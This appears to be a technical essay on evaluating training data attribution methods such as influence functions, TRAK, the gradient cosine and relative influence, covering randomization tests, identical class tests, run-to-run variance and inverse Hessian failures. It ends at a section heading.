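Hanawa and colleagues mark last-layer distance and last-layer cosine as passing, and the last-layer dot product and all three all-layer measures as failing, although the test's definition sets no correlation limit. Their only numerical reason is that the failing measures had correlations of "more than 0.7" on MNIST and Vehicle. Applying a limit of 0.7 to each measure's worst dataset reproduces every verdict.

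But they also use a much stricter standard in their full table of correlations, where they highlight only values between −0.088 and 0.088. Last-layer distance falls outside this range on four of the seven networks and reaches 0.62 on Segment. Last-layer cosine falls clearly outside it on three and reaches 0.60 on Segment. If a measure had to stay inside the range on every dataset, all six hidden-layer measures would fail, and they would all still fail if the limit were 0.5.

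The difference between 0.62 and 0.79 is smaller than the words "passed" and "failed" suggest. For scores with a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a rank correlation of 0.62 means that the trained and random networks put about 72% of pairs of training examples in the same order, compared with about 80% at 0.79 and 50% for unrelated rankings. The averages over the seven networks are also not far apart, at 0.19 and 0.16 for the two passing measures and 0.29 to 0.44 for the four failing ones.

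The strict range also has problems. For the training sets in the study, the 95% range for a true correlation of zero runs from about ±0.095 on Vehicle to ±0.025 on AGNews. That range applies to a single correlation, but every figure in the table is an average over many test points and ten runs. Hanawa and colleagues also tried measures that use the distance between gradients instead of their dot product. About half of the correlations for these measures fall outside the range, though none is larger than 0.18 in absolute value, and it is hard to see what practical harm a correlation of −0.13 would do.

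A second trained network would be a better baseline, but the study doesn't include one. Relevance scores can differ even between two networks trained from different random starts, so a correlation of 0.2 with a random network is stronger evidence that a measure depends on training if two trained networks correlate at 0.9 than if they correlate at 0.3. It is also uncertain whether a good method must score near zero, since *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports informative attribution scores from untrained networks as large as ResNet-9, an image classifier.

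### The label of the test point

The near-zero results of the gradient measures, which look like the clearest passes in the study, may be partly trivial. These measures need a label for the test point and use the one the model predicts. The paper's definition keeps the test point and its label fixed when the random model replaces the trained one, but the numbers fit better if the random model supplied its own predicted label.

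Take a random classifier that gives each of $C$ classes a probability of about $1/C$. The dot product of two residuals is then $1-1/C$ if the labels match and $-1/C$ if they don't. For logistic regression on images or word counts, where no input value is negative, the gradient dot product and cosine therefore rank every training example with the test point's label above all the others. The trained model's gradient cosine also strongly favors examples with that label. Suppose both rankings put the same block of examples on top, a fraction $q=1/C$ of the training set, and are otherwise unrelated. Their rank correlation would be

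$$\rho \approx 3q(1-q) ,$$

which is 0.56 for the four classes of AGNews and 0.27 for the ten classes of MNIST. Hanawa and colleagues report 0.04 and −0.03 for the gradient cosine with logistic regression.

If the random model chooses its own label, however, it agrees with the trained model only a fraction $q$ of the time. When they disagree, different blocks are on top and the correlation is about $-3q^2$. The average is

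$$q\cdot 3q(1-q)-(1-q)\cdot 3q^2 = 0 .$$

So a changed label is enough to bring the average to zero, even if the measure uses nothing else from the network. For example, a crude rule could rank all training examples with the predicted label ahead of the rest, with random order within each group. Its expected correlation is zero if the label comes from the random model. If the label stays fixed, the correlation is 0.27 with ten classes, still far below 0.7. The rule also scores 100% on the identical class test, but it would do badly on the identical subclass test because it doesn't distinguish between subclasses.

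To rule this out, one can give both models the same label for each test point and report the correlation within each training class. Any remaining drop then has to come from something other than the label.

### A scorer that returns random numbers

A random number generator passes the test even more cleanly, without using labels. If it draws a new number for every pair of test point and training example, the correlation for one test point over 5,000 training examples is typically within 0.014 of zero, and the average over 500 test points is typically within about 0.0006. It would score 0.00 everywhere in a table like the one above, at least as good as any real measure.

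The identical class test detects a random scorer, which should perform at chance level on it according to *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024). Bareeva and colleagues include a random scorer as a baseline when they compare attribution methods on ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, but they do not list weight randomization among the tests for that comparison.

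Real measures can also pass without being useful. The influence function stays within 0.06 of zero, yet on the small CIFAR-10 network its top example has the predicted class for only 10% of test points, which is chance. The Fisher kernel also passes on every dataset, but it has the lowest average of all fourteen measures on the identical class test. The influence function passes easily because its derivation assumes weights at a minimum of the training loss. Random weights are far from a minimum, so the ranking computed from them does not estimate the effect of removing training examples. There is therefore no reason to expect the ranking from the trained weights to agree with it, whether or not that ranking is correct.

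Binder and colleagues found the same weakness when the test is applied to heat maps. Hanawa and colleagues' study is partly protected against it because they base their recommendation of the gradient cosine on all three tests together.

### Larger models

The models were small even for 2021. Twelve of the thirteen have at most 31,000 weights, and the smallest has 76. Part of the reason is that the influence function requires inverting the Hessian, which for MobileNetV2 would have nearly five trillion entries. MobileNetV2 is the only model on which all six hidden-layer measures score within 0.07 of zero. The high correlations come from networks with 1,000 to 12,000 weights, so they may be weak evidence of how the measures behave on deep networks.

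Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues repeated the test on a larger model the same year, in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021). They used BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on two tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They computed gradients only for the last linear layer, and similarities only on the layer that feeds it.

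| Measure | SST | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, distance | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| Last layer, cosine | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Last layer, dot product | 0.005 | −0.002 |
| Influence function | −0.296 | 0.018 |
| Representer points | −0.217 | 0.053 |
| Relative influence | −0.021 | 0.013 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.290 | 0.017 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.021 | 0.012 |

The measures rank in nearly the reverse of their earlier order. The last-layer dot product, which failed in Hanawa and colleagues' tests, is closest to zero on both tasks. The influence function and the gradient dot product, which had passed everywhere, are farthest from zero on SST. Pezeshkpour and colleagues find the negative values curious and suggest that gradient measures without normalization may be inferior. The evidence for that is weak, since the same measures are close to zero on MNLI. The paper reports one number per measure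 and task, without showing how much it varies across random networks, and doesn't specify whether the random model kept BERT's pre-trained weights below the classification layer.

Their retraining experiment gives a further reason for doubt, because the influence function, which had the worst correlation, did slightly better than the last-layer dot product, which had the best. For each of 50 test sentences from SST, they removed the 500 of 6,920 training sentences that a measure ranked highest and retrained the model. The probability of the originally predicted class fell by an average of 0.526 for the influence function and 0.513 for the dot product, compared with 0.021 when the removed sentences were chosen at random.

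Sources also disagree about how to judge negative values. Bareeva and colleagues' 2024 paper treats a lower correlation as better, while the current documentation for quanda, their software toolkit, treats values "closer to 0" as better, so −0.296 could be either the best result in the table or the worst. The documentation sets no passing threshold. Quanda offers a ready-made version of the test for four models, the largest of which are BERT and the image classifier ResNet-50, but not for GPT-2, the only text-generating model in the collection.

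## Attribution scores from untrained networks that still predict retraining

A weight-randomization test uses a network with random weights to represent the absence of learning. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, showed that for several attribution methods, scores computed on untrained networks still predict how trained networks behave. The researchers tested this because most attribution methods require at least one complete training run, so nobody can use them to choose data before training starts.

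### Three models and two yardsticks

Zhang and colleagues tested influence functions, TracIn, representer points and TRAK on three models: a logistic regression and a three-layer network on MNIST, and a ResNet-9 that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs as cats or dogs. They ran TracIn with a single checkpoint, which reduces it to the gradient dot product times a constant.

One measure was the linear datamodeling score, with 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples. The networks retrained on subsets for this measure were trained normally, and only the attribution scores came from random weights. The other measure was the detection of wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples and measured how well the scores separated flipped labels from correct ones. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped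 example is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

TRAK was clearly informative on both measures, and averaging over more random networks improved it. Influence functions and TracIn were weaker but still above chance. Representer points were close to chance. Random weights violate the assumptions behind representer points, but this cannot fully explain the poor result, because they also violate the assumptions behind influence functions, which did better.

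Zhang and colleagues show these results only as bars, without values, so it is hard to say how much skipping training lowers the score. With trained ResNet-9 networks, TRAK reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.32 on the cats and dogs. Park and colleagues computed TRAK on ResNet-9 networks for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, stopping training early, and their results suggest that the drop is large. The score was 0.100 after one pass through the data, 0.204 after five, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25.

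A separate experiment used the 2019 language model GPT-2 and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. TRAK scored 0.1821 with the pretrained model and 0.1613 after fine-tuning on WikiText-2, although the task was to predict the behavior of fine-tuned models. The gap of 0.021 is small. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 0.1689 for TRAK on a fine-tuned GPT-2, so two measurements of nominally the same thing differ by 0.008. Zhang and colleagues also kept the 60% of training passages that scored highest under each model and fine-tuned a fresh GPT-2 on them. Both selections gave a lower evaluation loss than random selection, and they did about equally well.

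This result is useful for data selection, but it has little bearing on randomization tests because it comes from pretrained weights, not random ones. GPT-2 had already learned a lot about English before it was trained on WikiText-2, and randomizing its weights would destroy that knowledge.

### Why gradients at initialization carry information

Let $f(z)$ be the network's output on a test point, for example the log-odds of its label, and let $L_i$ be the loss on training example $z_i$. Suppose training takes very small gradient steps on all the examples at once. By the chain rule, the output then changes at the rate

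$$\frac{df(z)}{dt} = -\sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f(z_i)}\;\nabla f(z_i)^\top \nabla f(z) ,$$

where the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. The derivative $\partial L_i/\partial f(z_i)$ is large while the network is wrong about example $i$ and fades once the network has fitted it. The dot product $\nabla f(z_i)^\top \nabla f(z)$ is called the neural tangent kernel, and it says how far a push on the output for $z_i$ also moves the output for $z$.

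The kernel depends on the weights, so it generally changes during training, but it hardly changes in very wide networks with suitably scaled weights. In such networks, the gradients at initialization determine the whole course of training, so one could calculate the outcome for any subset of the data without training a network. Park and colleagues use the same equation, with the trained network's gradients held fixed, to justify TRAK's random projections.

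This also suggests why TRAK does best on untrained networks. Its central factor, $\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i$, is the weight that a least-squares fit on the projected gradients gives to example $i$'s target when it predicts the test point. TRAK therefore does a simple form of training itself and needs the network only for its gradients, whereas a gradient dot product accounts for only a single small training step. Zhang and colleagues suggest more simply that influence functions and TracIn may be weaker methods on trained networks too. Using more networks helps because each random network gives a noisy version of the average kernel, and averaging removes some of the noise.

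The three models don't provide equally strong evidence. In logistic regression, the gradient of a class's raw score is the input itself, whatever the weights are. Random weights affect the attribution scores only through the predicted probabilities, so it would be surprising if they destroyed the information. ResNet-9 is a harder test because its kernel changes as it learns, and the rise from 0.100 to 0.308 during training suggests that this change matters.

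An untrained ResNet-9 can contribute only its architecture and the pixels and labels it receives. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of how much each contributes. They used TRAK scores from other kinds of trained model to try to predict how retrained ResNet-9 networks behave on cats and dogs.

| Model that supplied the scores | Weights, relative to ResNet-9 | Linear datamodeling score |
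|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 |
| Three-layer network | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Convolutional network without skip connections | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 |

Logistic regression gradients contain little besides the pixels and the label, so these alone predict little about retraining. A tiny network with a design similar to ResNet-9's does far better. The poor result for ResNet-18 shows that the architectures have to be quite close. Training the substitute models to imitate a trained ResNet-9 made their outputs more similar to its outputs but hardly changed how well their scores predicted retraining.

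### Whether this contradicts the randomization test

Hanawa and colleagues found correlations near zero between the gradient measures' scores from trained and random networks. These correlations need not be clearly positive, even if random networks give informative scores.

Suppose each training example has a true score $t$, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The trained network yields scores $a = 0.3\,t + e$ and the random network yields $b = 0.3\,t + e'$, where the errors $e$ and $e'$ are unrelated to $t$ and to each other and bring each variance up to 1. Each set of scores has a correlation of 0.3 with the truth. Their correlation with each other is

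$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09 ,$$

because the true scores are all they have in common. This value only just misses the range that Hanawa and colleagues treated as compatible with zero, yet both sets of scores are equally good.

A value of 0.3 is realistic for the better methods. If a network's output were exactly the sum of its training examples' true scores, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets of a fixed size would equal the correlation between estimated and true scores. TRAK's 0.32 on trained ResNet-9 networks therefore corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.32 with the true scores, or somewhat higher if noise in the retrained networks lowers the measured value.

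Without the assumption of independent errors, two sets of scores that each correlate 0.3 with the truth can have any correlation with each other between −0.82 and 1. Two sets of scores are guaranteed to correlate positively with each other only if the squares of their correlations with the truth add up to more than 1. Two networks with the same architecture and data probably share some errors, which would raise the correlation between their scores.

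Requiring zero correlation between a method's scores on the trained and random networks can penalize a perfect attribution method. Suppose a method's scores on the trained network equal the true ones, and its scores on the random network still correlate 0.3 with the truth. Its trained and random scores then correlate 0.3 with each other, so it would look worse on the randomization test than the mediocre method in the example. A moderate positive correlation is therefore not a defect in itself, and a correlation near zero does not show that the random network's scores are uninformative.

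The two studies don't contradict each other, but neither tests this reconciliation. Hanawa and colleagues did not include TRAK, and Zhang and colleagues compared scores from untrained networks with retraining results rather than with scores from trained networks.

### One trained model or a training recipe

An untrained network can help to explain a trained one under the linear datamodeling score because the score doesn't depend on any particular trained model. It measures how well a method predicts what happens, usually on average, when someone applies the same architecture and training procedure to different data. Zhang and colleagues consider this a limitation because the score evaluates how well a method describes a training recipe, whereas methods such as TracIn aim to explain a single training run.

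The distinction matters because two runs of one recipe give different networks. Let $\hat f$ be the output that an attribution method predicts for some training set and $f$ the output that a training run actually produces. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big] .$$

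A better method can shrink the squared gap between $\hat f$ and the average output, but no method that models only the training data can remove the variance of $f$ around that average, which comes from the random starting weights and data order.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variance by fixing the starting weights and the data order, so there is a definite answer to how this specific model would have turned out with different data. Their method differentiates through the entire training run to measure how the weight of each training example affects the final output. When they dropped random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, the method's predictions for a ResNet-9 had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. The method takes three to five times as much compute as training for each test point. It also requires a training procedure that responds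 smoothly to small changes in the data weights, which standard procedures often do not.

Averaging accurate attribution scores for single models over many random seeds gives accurate scores for the training recipe, but the recipe's scores can't be used to recover those of a single model. Scores from untrained networks have so far proved accurate only for the recipe.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat the training recipe as the proper object of study and ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs, not just the average. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbor barely shifted the average but made predictions vary much more from run to run. The usual linear datamodeling score, which they describe as ranking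 data by its effect on the mean, would not reflect the neighbor's importance.

### How much scores differ between training runs

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) measured how well scores from different trained networks agree. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 MNIST images, and computed scores for 200 test images. They then repeated the training with different starting weights or a different data order. They also averaged the scores over 20 networks and compared the result with the average over another 20.

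| Measure | New starting weights | New data order | Averages over 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.130 |
| Influence function | 0.014 | 0.066 | −0.004 |
| TracIn, from saved copies | 0.830 | 0.954 | 0.936 |
| Representer points | 0.906 | 0.982 | 0.995 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.664 | 0.774 | 0.749 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.867 | 0.956 | 0.991 |

The values are rank correlations. The correlation for leave-one-out retraining is near zero, so even an example's directly measured effect does not carry over from one starting point to another.

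The high correlations may partly reflect the labels, because there are only two classes and the label enters the gradient. If both rankings put the images with the test image's label first, that alone gives a correlation of 0.75, and agreement within the classes can add at most 0.25. The gradient cosine's 0.867 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.47 within each class. The top of the rankings is consistent with this weaker agreement. Only 55% of the images in the gradient cosine's top tenth stay there when the starting weights change, and 35% do in the same experiment with handwritten letters A and B.

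Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that scores are accurate. K and Søgaard planted a visual trigger in 100 training images and changed their labels, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the trigger. On the digits, all the averaged measures ranked the planted images as more influential than clean ones. On the letters, representer points failed to do this, even though they were among the most stable measures.

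Noise of this kind can be larger than the effect of a single example. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained a two-layer convolutional network on two small datasets, one of 150 MNIST images of three digits and one of 500 CIFAR-10 images. They trained from ten different starting points, with and without each training image, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. For every pair of training and test images, they tested whether the change in test loss was distinguishable from the variation between the networks. The average p-value for true retraining was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. When only the composition of the training batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting weights were the larger source of noise.

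The gradient cosine had an average p-value of 0.003 on MNIST, although the effect it was supposed to estimate varied widely. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfidence, since a score can hardly be a reliable estimate of such a variable effect. They also found that none of the average scores they examined correlated with the average effect of leaving an image out. They advise trusting attribution only for pairs whose effect is consistent across runs, which exist but are rare.

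Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret this sort of evidence more favorably and describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained networks only slightly, so detecting the change takes many runs, and a low correlation with one noisy run does not show that a method is wrong. In their own tests, common methods approximated the leave-one-out distribution well. The size of the intervention also helps explain why scores that fail against leave-one-out retraining can do better on the linear datamodeling score. If the effects of individual examples add up, the outputs for random halves of a 5,000-example training set vary about 35 times as much as the individual effects do, so the effect of the data is much more likely to be detectable above the noise.

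Other work has tried to include the noise between training runs in the definition of influence. In 2025, *f-INE* proposed a measure based on hypothesis testing, on the grounds that the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next.

### The retrained-model control

A randomization test should therefore report the correlation between two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights, $\rho_{TT}$, as well as the correlation between a trained and a random network, $\rho_{TR}$. For a small classifier, this requires one more training run. Both correlations should be taken within each training class, with the test point's label held fixed.

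If $\rho_{TT}$ is high and $\rho_{TR}$ is low, training shapes the ranking in a reproducible way. If both are low, the low $\rho_{TR}$ is not evidence of this, because retraining changes the ranking as much as randomizing the weights does. The influence function seems to fall in the second case. Its correlation with a random network was near zero in tests by Hanawa and colleagues, but its correlation between two trained networks was only 0.014 in tests by K and Søgaard. The gradient cosine looks better, with a correlation near zero in the first comparison and 0.867 in the second, or perhaps 0.47 once labels are discounted. However, the two studies used different networks and datasets, and neither measured both correlations.

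A third correlation, $\rho_{RR}$, between two different random networks, allows a numerical correction. Spearman devised a formula for estimating how strongly two quantities are related when the measurements of both are noisy. Applied here, it is

$$\frac{\rho_{TR}}{\sqrt{\rho_{TT}\;\rho_{RR}}} ,$$

and it estimates the correlation between the reproducible parts of the trained and random scores. (The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for ranks.) Take $\rho_{TR}=0.09$. If $\rho_{TT}$ and $\rho_{RR}$ are both 0.9, the corrected value is 0.1, and training has almost completely changed what the measure picks up. In the earlier example, where every network's scores consist of the truth plus independent errors, $\rho_{TT}$ and $\rho_{RR}$ are also 0.09. The corrected value is then 1, which means that training has changed nothing in the reproducible part of the ranking. The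 correction becomes unstable when either correlation in the denominator is close to zero, as it would be for the influence function.

A low $\rho_{TT}$ is a fault only if the scores are meant to describe the training recipe. Two trained networks may rely on different examples, in which case correct scores for them should differ. Telling such differences from errors requires changing the data and retraining with the same starting weights and data order, as Ilyas and Engstrom do.

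## Dot-product measures that fail the identical class test

The influence function and the Fisher kernel pass the weight-randomization test on every dataset, but they usually fail to rank an example of the predicted class first. In the identical class test by Hanawa and colleagues, the influence function had an average success rate of 0.372 and the Fisher kernel 0.226. If the classes were equally common, a random ranking would average about 0.17 on the same models. The gradient dot product averaged 0.701, but its results varied widely.

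| Measure | Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | TREC | AGNews | Vehicle | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Neural network | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Influence function | Logistic regression | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Fisher kernel | Neural network | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Fisher kernel | Logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
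| Gradient dot product | Neural network | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Gradient dot product | Logistic regression | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Random ranking | Equally common classes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The CIFAR-10 network in the table is the small convolutional one. On the larger MobileNetV2, the gradient dot product scored only 0.26.

The influence function is at chance level on four of the six neural networks. It does much better with logistic regression, averaging 0.53 compared with 0.21 for the neural networks. This fits the theory, since the derivation of the influence function requires a convex loss, which logistic regression has. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't fit, because the influence function is at chance there even with logistic regression. The Fisher kernel averages 0.23 with both kinds of model.

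Dot products of hidden representations can fail in the same way. On Segment, the last-layer dot product matches the predicted class for 17% of test points, compared with 97% for the cosine on the same layer. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the figures are 20% and 78%. But on the two text datasets, the dot product does slightly better than the cosine, with 93% against 89% on TREC and 89% against 85% on AGNews.

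Hanawa and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the test, in which all ten top-ranked examples must have the predicted label. The influence function never exceeded 24% on this version, and the Fisher kernel never exceeded 8%.

### Why long gradients rank first

Each of these measures is a dot product, $\phi^\top\phi_i$, between a vector for the test point and one for the training example. For the gradient dot product, $\phi$ is the loss gradient $g$. For the influence function it is $H^{-1/2}g$, the gradient rescaled by the Hessian, and for the Fisher kernel it is $F^{-1/2}g$. For a fixed test point, the ranking depends on the length of $\phi_i$ times its cosine with $\phi$.

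Since a cosine is never more than 1, example $j$ is certain to rank above example $i$ if

$$\lVert\phi_i\rVert < \lVert\phi_j\rVert\,\cos(\phi,\phi_j) .$$

The direction of $\phi_i$ does not appear in this condition. Even an example that points in the same direction as the test point ranks below one that is barely aligned with it but has a large enough norm.

Suppose a test example has gradient (1, 0), a training example of the same class has gradient (0.9, 0.1), and an outlier has gradient (3, 30). The dot products with the test gradient are 0.9 and 3, so the outlier ranks first. The cosines are 0.99 and 0.10, which reverses the order. The outlier's gradient has a length of about 30, compared with about 0.9 for the same-class example, so the outlier ranks first by dot product for every test gradient within about 88 degrees of its own, which is nearly half of all directions.

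Hanawa and colleagues found this pattern on the small CIFAR-10 network. Few training photographs had extremely long vectors, yet the influence function, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product selected only those. The same few photographs ranked highest for many test photographs of different classes. This can explain a success rate near chance, because each training photograph has only one label and can match only the test photographs for which the model predicts that label.

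In logistic regression, the length of an example's gradient is the length of the residual times the length of the input, so badly fitted examples have long gradients. If the model gives an example's label a probability of 0.99 and one other class the remaining 0.01, the residual has a length of about 0.014. If it gives the label 0.05 and one wrong class 0.95, the length is about 1.34, so the second gradient is 95 times as long for inputs of equal length.

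### Two news headlines

An appendix to the 2021 study lists the top-ranked headlines for two randomly chosen AGNews test headlines that the network classified correctly. One was "Kerry widens lead in California, poll finds", in the class World. The other, in Sci/Tech, was about people ineligible to buy shares in Google's stock market launch.

| Measure | Top headline for the Kerry poll (World) | Top headline for the Google shares (Sci/Tech) |
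|---|---|---|
| Influence function | The death of a Greek judoka (Sports) | Matching wits on politics (Sports) |
| Fisher kernel | Linux's latest moneymaker (Business) | A "bin Laden" tape urging an attack on oil (Business) |
| Gradient dot product | A judge adjourning a trial (World) | This week in gaming (Sci/Tech) |
| Relative influence | A family dispute over Arafat's medical records (World) | Congress investigating a drug regulator (Business) |
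| Gradient cosine | A poll with Bush two points ahead of Kerry (World) | Google's response to a controversy in China (Sci/Tech) |

The influence function and the Fisher kernel fail both times. The gradient dot product passes both times, but the headlines it returns share little with the test headline beyond the broad class, so passing this test does not guarantee a sensible example. Relative influence fails on the Google headline, which is atypical because its success rate on this network rounds to 100%.

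### Outliers that top many lists

Barshan and colleagues had already described the problem when they introduced relative influence. They took 10,000 test images from each of two datasets and recorded which training image the influence function ranked first for each test image. If no two test images shared a top-ranked training image, each dataset would yield 10,000 different training images.

| Model | Measure | Different images ranked first | Average probability of their labels |
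|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Influence function | 2,704 | 0.168 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Relative influence | 8,776 | 0.938 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Influence function | 2,279 | 0.431 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Relative influence | 8,336 | 0.931 |

The last column gives the probability the model assigns to the training images' own labels. The low values for the influence function mean that its top images are mostly ones the model fits badly.

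Relative influence follows from a constraint. Changing the weight of training example $i$ by $\epsilon$ changes the test loss by about $\epsilon\, g^\top F^{-1}g_i$ in size. It also changes the model's losses in general, by an expected squared amount of about $\epsilon^2\, g_i^\top F^{-1}g_i$. If this second quantity may not exceed $\delta^2$, the largest permitted $\epsilon$ is $\delta/\sqrt{g_i^\top F^{-1}g_i}$, and the largest possible effect on the test loss is

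$$\delta\;\frac{|g^\top F^{-1}g_i|}{\sqrt{g_i^\top F^{-1}g_i}} .$$

An outlier that would change the whole model gets only a small change in weight, so it no longer ranks first in every list. Barshan and colleagues rank examples by the absolute value of this score, whereas Hanawa and colleagues keep the sign, so only helpful examples can rank first.

A measure that favors outliers can still pass the identical class test if those outliers have the same label as the test input. Barshan and colleagues also trained a network to guess which language a surname comes from. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the influence function's top six were all Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Jugai. Relative influence returned names ending in "kov", such as Gasyukov. Both lists pass the test because every name on them has the training label "Russian".

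### Dividing out the length

If vector length causes the failures, replacing the dot product with cosine similarity should fix them. Hanawa and colleagues tried this for the influence function, whose cosine version is relative influence, and for the Fisher kernel.

| Success rate | Influence function | With cosine | Fisher kernel | With cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 12 models | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
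| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

Normalization fixes the failure in almost every case. The normalized influence function averages 0.91 when CIFAR-10 is excluded, but it stays close to chance on CIFAR-10 with both models. Replacing the cosine with the distance between the rescaled gradients gives similar results, with 0.14 for the influence function on the small network and 0.82 for the Fisher kernel.

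Since a cosine ignores length, the rescaled gradients on CIFAR-10 must point in unhelpful directions. The original gradients do not have this problem, since their cosine succeeds on 99% of test points for the same network. The problem must therefore come from the rescaling, either from the inverse Hessian itself or from how Hanawa and colleagues computed it.

### How the inverse Hessian can go wrong

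Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides each component of a gradient by the curvature in that direction, so small components in flat directions can become large. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other, and the gradients of two examples are (1, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.98, but their relative influence is −0.83 because the small disagreement in the flat direction now outweighs the agreement in the steep one. This may correctly describe the effect of removing data if the true curvature is 0.001, but it is meaningless if 0.001 is an estimate with an error of 0.01.

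Damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, limits the effect. With $\lambda=0.1$, the relative influence in the example becomes 0.78. As $\lambda$ grows further, the damped Hessian approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and relative influence approaches the gradient cosine. So on CIFAR-10, normalized influence must score close to 99% at some amount of damping, though little of the curvature information is left at that point. A class-test result for an influence function therefore means little without the damping value. Hanawa and colleagues mention the conjugate gradient method for approximating the inverse, but they give no damping value in their description of the experiments.

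In a neural network, the Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions. Zhu and Cangelosi note that this often happens when training stops before the weights reach a minimum, and that the conjugate gradient method assumes a matrix without negative curvature. Relative influence may then be undefined, because its denominator can contain the square root of a negative number.

Negative curvature can't explain the failure with logistic regression, whose Hessian never has any. There, a comparison with the Fisher kernel is more revealing. Let $p_i$ be the vector of class probabilities for training input $x_i$. The Hessian of the average loss is

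$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_i p_i^\top\big)\otimes x_i x_i^\top ,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The training labels have dropped out. If one computes the Fisher matrix as Barshan and colleagues define it, by averaging over the labels that the model itself predicts, the result is exactly the same matrix. The influence function and the Fisher kernel should then give identical rankings for every logistic regression.

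But on CIFAR-10, their normalized versions succeed on 13% and 99% of test points. On TREC, the unnormalized influence function succeeds on 86% and the unnormalized Fisher kernel on 24%. Differences this large must come from how Hanawa and colleagues estimated or inverted the two matrices. For example, a common shortcut computes the Fisher matrix from the observed labels only, which gives a different matrix. The results for these two measures therefore depend on numerical choices as well as the formulas.

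Barshan and colleagues' own experiment on CIFAR-10 also suggests that the failure is avoidable. Their convolutional network was about as accurate as the one in the 2021 study (73% against 72%) and had about twice as many weights, and they used a damping value of 0.1. For the test photographs they display, relative influence mostly returns similar-looking training photographs of the right class. They also report that the Hessian and the Fisher matrix yield similar examples in practice. They did not count class matches over the whole test set, so the comparison is only suggestive.

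Zhu and Cangelosi used a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian but has no negative curvature. They tested small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and clothing, and much larger networks on photographs of flowers and food. In the cases they show, the most helpful training examples mostly belong to the test image's class, even without normalization. For a handwritten 0, the top examples were other 0s and occasionally 6s. Here again, the evidence is a selection of pictures, with no success rate.

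Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) compared approximations directly in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They trained a finished model a little further with and without a given training example, measured the difference in the loss on a test point, and checked how well various scores matched these measured effects. An iterative approximation of the influence function did consistently worse with the true Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton matrix, and agreement improved as they increased the damping. This makes the unmodified Hessian a plausible cause of what went wrong on CIFAR-10 in the 2021 study, but does not establish that it was the cause.

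### Influence is not similarity

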